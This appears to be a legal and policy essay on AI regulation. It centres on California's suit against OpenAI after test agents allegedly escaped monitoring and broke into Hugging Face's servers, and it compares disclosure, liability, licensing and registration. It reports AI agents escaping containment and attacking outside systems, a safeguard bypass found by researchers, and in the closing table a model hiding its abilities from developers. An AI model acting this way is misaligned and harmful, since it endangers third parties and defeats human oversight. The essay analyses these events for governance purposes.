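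It is also uncertain whether Hugging Face would count as a consumer. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers when a seller cheated them, but an AI company with its own security staff fits that category less well. Hugging Face's users might fit it better.

### California's claims against OpenAI

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance rules, which cover harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The lawsuit's allegations of deficient safety procedures and "misleading statements to consumers and the public", quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), support different claims.

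| Claim | What California alleges | Does it depend on what OpenAI said? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring but did not provide them | Yes |
| Unfair practice | OpenAI tested models that it knew were dangerous without adequate oversight | No |
| Public nuisance | The tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet | No |

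The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. California has to prove only that the assurances were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

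The strength of this claim depends on OpenAI's exact words. Courts usually treat vague praise such as "robust safeguards" as sales talk that nobody should take literally. A statement that staff supervise every experiment is much easier to test. Omissions can also mislead. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents. That would help California if OpenAI gave the impression that it knew of only those 27.

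But Hugging Face's servers would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had said nothing. If California won on this claim alone, OpenAI could comply by announcing that its test environments sometimes leak.

The unfair-practice claim is about the testing itself. The complaint argues that OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. The second argument is close to the FTC's point about injuries that people cannot reasonably avoid. California's courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, some require a link to a policy in existing law, and others use the FTC's test.

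OpenAI's best argument on usefulness is that defenders need to know how well its models can hack. That is a reasonable defense of removing safeguards for the tests, but not of the poor monitoring.

OpenAI could also argue that California already has a law on frontier AI, SB 53, and that state officials decided the attack did not require a report under it. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in a 1999 case about cut-price mobile phones. It held that another law blocks an unfair-competition claim only if that law clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim. A legislature does not permit conduct just by failing to forbid it. SB 53 requires few precautions during testing, but it has no provision permitting developers to let agents attack other companies.

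**Public nuisance** claims fit outsiders best, because the victims need not be consumers or have believed any safety claim. In 2017 a California appeals court applied nuisance law to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. California should find it easier to prove who caused the harm in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, while the paint companies sold paint that other people put on walls.

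Showing that the harm is widespread enough may be harder. A break-in at one company does not obviously injure a community. The complaint also cites the other incidents, some involving databases of code and foreign governments' health records, and the danger to any system that uses the internet. A judge may accept this as a shared danger, or may see it as a series of separate attacks plus a fear of more.

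### What California could win

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of any money OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. Only the orders would directly protect outsiders from future harm. Courts cannot award damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so Hugging Face could not use this part of the case to recover the cost of its repairs.

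The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two, OpenAI's foundation and its main company. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. Penalties for statements can be far larger because statements reach many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of a very large number of brochures and other communications. A company could therefore pay much more for a widely read falsehood than for a dangerous experiment. Basing penalties on audience size makes sense if the aim is to protect customers, but it is a poor way to measure harm to people who never saw the statements.

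OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out. It also told Boone that it had created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, and that it wanted practical safety standards for the whole industry. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI monitored these tests badly. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the court had not decided whether any of the claims could proceed.

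### Other lawsuits and the FTC's inquiries

Florida had already combined the same kinds of claim in a June suit over ChatGPT. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The filing alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, whose victims may never have used it. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Florida's maximum penalty of $10,000 for each willful violation is four times California's.

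Florida also asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or staying silent about them, according to University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). British Columbia, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later attacked a school. A report to the police might have protected people who could not have used a warning on the product.

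Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media. The new suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, which is a more familiar subject for consumer law.

The FTC is investigating frontier developers but has not publicly accused any of them of breaking the law over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar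 demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could change how it designs its models.

Unlike SB 53, these subpoenas may already let officials demand internal records instead of waiting for a company's summary. The FTC's power to punish is weaker. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of getting money back for consumers. A first case would probably end in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company broke it.

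### The reward for promising less

If the law punishes only broken promises, a company can protect itself by promising less. Suppose a specific safety promise would earn a developer $2 million in goodwill, but there is a 30 percent chance that the developer will later want to break it, which would cost $10 million in penalties and legal fees. The expected cost is $3 million, so the developer is better off promising nothing. With a $50 million penalty, developers that had already made the promise would take more care to keep it, but the others would have even more reason to stay vague.

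An early dispute under SB 53 depended on how a company's safety framework was worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards in case it worked against its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the original wording was clear.

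Even if the Midas Project was right, OpenAI could have made the same release lawful by rewriting a sentence and publishing its reasons for the change. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had done what it said it would, so a ruling would not have settled whether the model was safe to release.

That same month, Anthropic in effect replaced a limit on its conduct with more disclosure. Since 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its revised policy dropped that promise and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The policy also committed Anthropic to the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

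The timing fits the theory that legal risk discourages promises, since SB 53 had made frameworks enforceable less than two months earlier. But Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors continued. OpenAI had also loosened its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, by allowing itself to relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Competition probably explains much of the retreat, and the threat of lawsuits may have added to it, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

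A law can reduce the problem by specifying what companies must promise, but SB 53 specifies only the subjects a framework must cover. Large customers may also insist on specific commitments in their contracts, though mostly about risks to themselves. Unfairness claims help more, because keeping quiet doesn't protect a developer from them.

Companies may also become less willing to admit danger. On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, citing the companies' own warnings as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says "Defendants are not wrong" about the dangers they describe. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that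 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

These statements are hardly deceptive if the plaintiffs think they are true. Telling the public about a 25 percent chance of disaster does not let anyone avoid it, so the case depends on the companies' conduct being unlawful or unfair. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) makes clear that the plaintiffs want to stop development, and a judge may well think that is a decision for legislators. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property. California's highest court made this easier in 2023 by letting an organization count resources it diverted to respond to the practice it was challenging.

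If the suit succeeds, companies' lawyers will have a new reason to advise executives to say less about catastrophe. But securities law encourages disclosure. Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in its filing to sell shares, and investors could sue if such a filing left out a serious known risk.

### When the state can make a company speak

A state might respond to vague promises by requiring more specific statements, but the First Amendment limits this because it protects companies from some compelled speech as well as from censorship. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends largely on what the company must say.

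The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device, saying they would owe no legal fees if they lost but not that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add this. A state may make an advertiser give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it is selling if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not too burdensome. Several appeals courts have extended this standard to other aims, such as protecting health. This extension matters for laws meant to protect third parties from harm rather than buyers from deception.

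In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the range of disclosures that qualify for the lenient standard. California had made clinics that opposed abortion post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. By five votes to four, the court refused to apply the lenient standard because the notice was about the state's services and abortion was controversial. Unlicensed centers also had to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact, the court ruled against California because the state had not shown a real problem and the notice was too burdensome. On a billboard, a notice of that length in as many as 13 languages could drown out a center's own message. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

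Courts can still block a required health warning if experts disagree about the danger. California's Proposition 65 would have required a cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The EPA and several other regulators disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the Constitution did not allow the state to require the warning. It rejected even a version that mentioned the EPA's view, because the message as a whole still conveyed that glyphosate was dangerous. The later *Durnell* ruling on Roundup labels concerned federal pesticide law, so it did not settle this constitutional question.

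*X Corp. v. Bonta* is closer to AI. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. California argued that the law only made companies be transparent about their own policies. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied the strictest standard and held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional, because it thought the law forced companies to take a position on disputed political questions in terms the state had chosen. In a settlement the next year, California agreed not to enforce that part.

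A developer could use this case against SB 53, since a safety framework also has to explain a company's policies on subjects the state has chosen. The comparison is imperfect because whether a model can help make a virus is a question about a product's safety, while deciding what counts as extremism is a judgment about other people's opinions. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own thresholds and wording. This makes it a weak limit on risk but helps protect it in court, because a developer that made those choices cannot easily complain that the state dictated what it said.

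The first important test for AI came in December 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the law took valuable secrets and unconstitutionally forced the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

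That is an early victory for California rather than a final ruling, and it may not help stronger laws much. Shen and colleagues complained that AB 2013's summaries are too general for their intended users, but that generality also makes it harder to argue that a summary gives away a secret. A law that made developers name every dataset would be more useful to copyright owners, but xAI would have a stronger argument against it.

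One California climate law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report how climate change threatens their finances. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended only the second law while it considered an appeal. The order fits the general tendency of courts to be more comfortable with measurements than with judgments about risk, but it is weak evidence because the court gave no reasons.

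For AI, the disclosures might rank like this, from safest to most exposed.

| What a developer would have to disclose | Likely reaction in court |
|---|---|
| How often its agents escaped, and when | Probably acceptable, since these are facts about its own operations |
| Whether monitoring was on during a test | Probably acceptable for the same reason |
| Its score on a safety test that the state chose | Less certain, because the developer may deny that the test measures danger |
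| Its own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe | Exposed, because this is an opinion on a disputed question |
| A warning in the state's words that its model could kill many people | Most exposed, because the developer may have to endorse a view that it rejects |

A state could reduce the risk to the third kind by requiring developers to publish the method with the score, and to the fourth by letting them explain their uncertainty. It might also ask developers to report sensitive judgments confidentially, since a company that reports to an official is not being made to deliver the state's message to its customers. But confidentiality is not a sure defense, and it removes the public pressure that made chemical companies respond.

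The facts at the top of the table are also the easiest for an auditor to check, so lawmakers lose little by starting with them. Outsiders can learn much less from them about what might happen next. A state that wants to prevent the next escape can require monitoring directly. Developers might argue that parts of an AI model are speech, but that would do little to help them against a rule that their agents must stay off other people's servers.

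## How disclosure compares with standards, licensing and liability

A duty to monitor agents could protect outsiders even if nobody read a developer's reports. But officials would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring and catch the developers that fall short. Every alternative to disclosure has its own problems, so a weakness in disclosure justifies choosing another rule only if that rule would work better.

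### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each method costs to run.

Liability usually works better when firms know more than officials, because a firm that understands its own risks and expects to pay for the harm they cause can choose its precautions better than an official can. AI developers know more than outsiders about how they train and test their models. But OpenAI's security leaders misunderstood what their own agents were doing in July, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to make a firm guard against a danger it has missed. Governments also have some information that developers lack, such as secret intelligence about likely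 attackers.

A large developer could compensate a hospital for a $20 million theft, but not the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The chance of a lawsuit also depends on whether victims can trace the harm to an AI model. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence, but a patient whose records leak may never learn that the thief used an AI model.

Both problems lower the returned share, s. For lawsuits, s is roughly the chance that victims sue and win, multiplied by the fraction of the damages that the firm can pay. If victims trace one hospital theft in twenty to the developer, which then pays in full, s is 0.05. If a developer worth $50 billion is certain to lose a lawsuit over a $1 trillion catastrophe, s is also 0.05.

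If a disclosure rule required developers to tell hospitals about thefts they discovered, victims might trace half of them, and s would rise to 0.5. The rule could not raise s for the catastrophe, because the firm would still have only $50 billion.

Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, since courts act only after an injury and a regulator needs staff every year. This difference matters less for frontier AI because there are few firms to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten in the United States. METR spent about 27 staff-weeks on its study of research speed at Anthropic. At that rate, an office investigating ten such questions at each of ten companies every year would need about 55 people.

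Liability therefore suits a traceable injury that the developer can afford to compensate, such as a break-in at one company, while regulation suits catastrophes and harms that nobody can trace. Shavell (1983) similarly concluded in the working-paper version that the state should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

The state can also combine regulation with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and some firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay damages. If a firm can be held liable even when it meets the legal minimum, it has a reason to deal with dangers that officials overlooked. That reason is weaker if following the rules protects the firm from lawsuits, as it now does for label warnings under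 federal pesticide law.

### What officials would have to know

Guha and colleagues examine whether four kinds of AI regulation, including disclosure, registration and auditing, are technically possible and whether the government could run them, and they find problems with all four. A disclosure law may require information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs experts to check what it receives. Registration, a duty to tell an authority that a model exists, needs a rule for which models to cover, and the models it covers may not be the risky ones. Auditing is expensive and needs uniform criteria and independent auditors.

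For AI, licensing would usually mean approval before release. It needs a safety standard that holds for every use of a general model, and it may also protect large companies from competition.

Each method changes a different part of the chain from a firm's knowledge to a safer product.

| Method | How it changes the six conditions | What the state must know |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | All six must still hold | What to ask, and whether the answers are true |
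| Registration | An official reads the report and may be able to act on it, but the firm must still know the risk and report it truthfully | Which models to cover, and when to suspend one |
| Auditing | Truthful reports become more likely, and auditors may find risks that the firm missed, but someone must still act on the findings | What to check, and which auditors are independent |
| Conduct standards | The firm must take a precaution whether or not any reader cares | Which precautions work, what they cost, and who is breaking the rule |
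| Licensing | The firm must look for the risk, and an official can refuse permission, but the evidence must still be true | How safe is safe enough, before the public has used the model |
| Liability | The firm can act on what it knows without reporting it, but it must know the risk and expect to pay | Who caused an injury and, in many cases, whether they were careless |

Licensing requires the most knowledge from regulators. If they set the threshold for approval wrong, they could reassure the public about a dangerous model or keep a useful one from everyone. They could start, as US drug law did in 1938, by refusing any model whose developer had not run adequate tests. They would still need to recognize a good test, but they would not first have to decide how much of each danger to accept.

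Conduct standards can start from what careful companies already do. Even without a theory of safe AI, a state could require the kind of monitoring that OpenAI now uses during hacking tests.

The best rule may be one that applies to someone other than AI developers. Guha and colleagues point out that anyone making a virus needs materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, so controls on suppliers may work better than controls on models. Models have become much more capable since that paper was written, but an attacker still needs the materials.

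### Current proposals

Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules to apply to companies rather than models. Laws such as SB 53 set their threshold by the number of calculations used to train a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom vetoed that month. The calculations are also hard to count when, for example, a developer has to restart a failed training run or uses one model to write training data for another.

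A law could instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power. Its rules could then apply to internal tests and security against dishonest employees, as well as products. The Hugging Face attack supports this approach because it came from an internal test. But the proposal mainly addresses whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies should have to do, and think the main task for now may be to learn more about the risks.

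*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry for the same purpose. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what dangers they know of, but they would not have to meet a safety standard. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, so officials could quickly stop most commercial use by suspending the registration.

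Unlike SB 53, the registry would give at least one reader of the disclosures the power to act. Its staff would also gain the expertise to run a stronger agency later. But officials would still need grounds for a suspension, and a criminal with a copy of the model would ignore the registry. Hadfield also leaves open how the system should treat models that a company uses only internally.

Hadfield would also let private companies develop and supply regulatory services, in what she calls regulatory markets. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among these bodies might produce better methods, or it might reward the most lenient body.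 To prevent such leniency, Ball would let the government withdraw a body's authority.

By Shavell's reasoning, the protection from lawsuits is the riskiest part, because it removes a second safeguard where the certifier may have missed a risk. Ball would keep liability for reckless companies and for harm caused by a developer's own use of its models. His example is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds people online, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did a year later.

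California has adopted part of this idea. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI, and AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. A software trade group objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

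Anthropic and OpenAI both want binding federal rules but have disagreed about whether a regulator should have the power to block a model. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to aircraft inspection, The Decoder reported.

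That same month, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal tests but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Mandatory testing without the power to block a release is a disclosure rule with better evidence, because officials would learn more about the danger without gaining any new power to act on it.

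OpenAI asked for more in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules. These would depend on what a model can do rather than how much computation its training used, and would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. Lehane also wanted governments to set standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not specify who could order a company to stop.

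One of OpenAI's requests would fill a gap in SB 53. If a model breached another organization's security during testing and reached protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing, so the disclosure would go to someone who can use it. OpenAI also endorsed AB 1864, a California bill that would make companies that sell synthetic genes follow federal screening standards, which is consistent with Guha and colleagues' argument about suppliers.

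Both companies could gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would draw accusations of this kind. Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to the few companies with the most capable systems. Others prefer voluntary rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes commitments by the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, although he thinks they leave questions unanswered.

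### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The federal government was meanwhile starting to control model releases without a law designed for that purpose. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order included a clause stating that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

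Anthropic released two models on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defenders could use it.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

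Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including weaker ones from other companies, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

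Anthropic then trained a filter that stopped the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

The two sides disagreed about how much the method let attackers do that they couldn't already do, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such methods by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easily people can find them. A licensing office would need a scale like this to treat companies equally.

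The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law can cover a copy of a model's weights, but a customer who sends the model questions over the internet never receives the weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the government has classified cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. The Commerce Department might reply that users could train a rival model on the model's answers.

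The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company released it only to a small group of partners, and on July 8 the administration approved a general release. In August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but they did not publish it.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps amount to licensing. He says the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that after Anthropic's experience no company can safely refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner added that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*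 (2026) had also called the system involuntary in practice.

Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to make the power temporary and require public disclosure and court review, so an administration cannot secretly favor its friends. This reverses the usual role of disclosure, because the public needs information about the regulator. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, should lead the evaluations instead of intelligence and cyber-defense agencies.

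The government's power to stop releases did not protect Hugging Face, because approval of the product did not cover internal tests. OpenAI's agents, some of them running on a version of GPT-5.6, began their attack three days after that model received approval.

### Whether disclosure leads to stronger rules or replaces them

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues fear that transparency satisfies lawmakers without protecting anyone. They call it a half measure, along with ethical codes, efforts to reduce bias, and giving individuals more control over their data. Companies can treat each of these as a formality, which gives the public an illusion of safety. Hartzog and colleagues want duties of loyalty and care, rules on product design, bans on the most dangerous systems, and a right for injured people to sue.

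They argue for this effect rather than measure it, but there is some evidence that it happens. When Governor Hochul objected to New York's original RAISE Act, she had a weaker text to copy in SB 53. SB 53 did not displace the stricter SB 1047 this way, because Newsom had vetoed that bill a year earlier.

Long delays fit the theory too. Congress took 32 years to move from requiring drug labels to requiring safety tests, and 41 years to add the 2009 limits on credit card fees to the Truth in Lending Act. But Congress might have waited just as long without the disclosure laws.

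In other cases, disclosure rules were followed by stronger requirements. The Toxics Release Inventory helped bring about limits on air pollution within about two years of the first reports. Illinois added yearly audits to its version of SB 53, and California passed its own auditing laws within a year of SB 53. OpenAI calls this state-led process "reverse federalism", and in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane predicts that similar state laws will grow into a national standard.

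Federal legislation could strengthen AI rules or keep them from getting stronger. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress required only disclosure and barred states from requiring more, disclosure would displace stronger rules. Congress did something similar in 1996, when it took away much of the states' power to judge the value of securities. Congress can avoid this by making any federal disclosure law a minimum that states may exceed.

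### Which rule for which risk

Risks that could be catastrophic but that nobody can yet measure are the hardest to match with a rule. A licensing office would have no good test to apply, but if regulators waited for evidence, they might act only after the catastrophe. Registration with a temporary power to suspend a model is a reasonable compromise. Officials would need less knowledge than they would to approve every model, and they could do more than read reports. They would sometimes stop a harmless model, so the law should let developers challenge a suspension quickly.

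| Type of risk | Example | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| People can avoid it once they know | An allergen in food, or a chatbot that stores private conversations | Disclosure is enough |
| Buyers or investors bear the loss and can compare firms | Poor restaurant hygiene, or frequent outages at an AI developer | Disclosure is enough if someone checks the facts |
| Buyers know about it but have no good alternative | An expensive short-term loan | Limits on the product |
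| It injures outsiders who can trace it to a firm that can pay | Agents break into one company's servers | Liability, with a duty to notify the victim |
| It causes many harms that nobody can trace | Thefts of hospital records with an AI model's help | Conduct standards, such as checking who uses a model's hacking abilities, with audits |
| It arises before a product is on sale | Agents escape from an internal test | Standards for monitoring and containment, with reports to an official who can stop the test |
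| It could cost more than the firm is worth | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Required tests and approval before release, with controls on suppliers of materials |
| It could be catastrophic, but nobody can measure it yet | A model hides its abilities from its developer | Registration, incident reports and outside investigation, with a temporary power to suspend the model |
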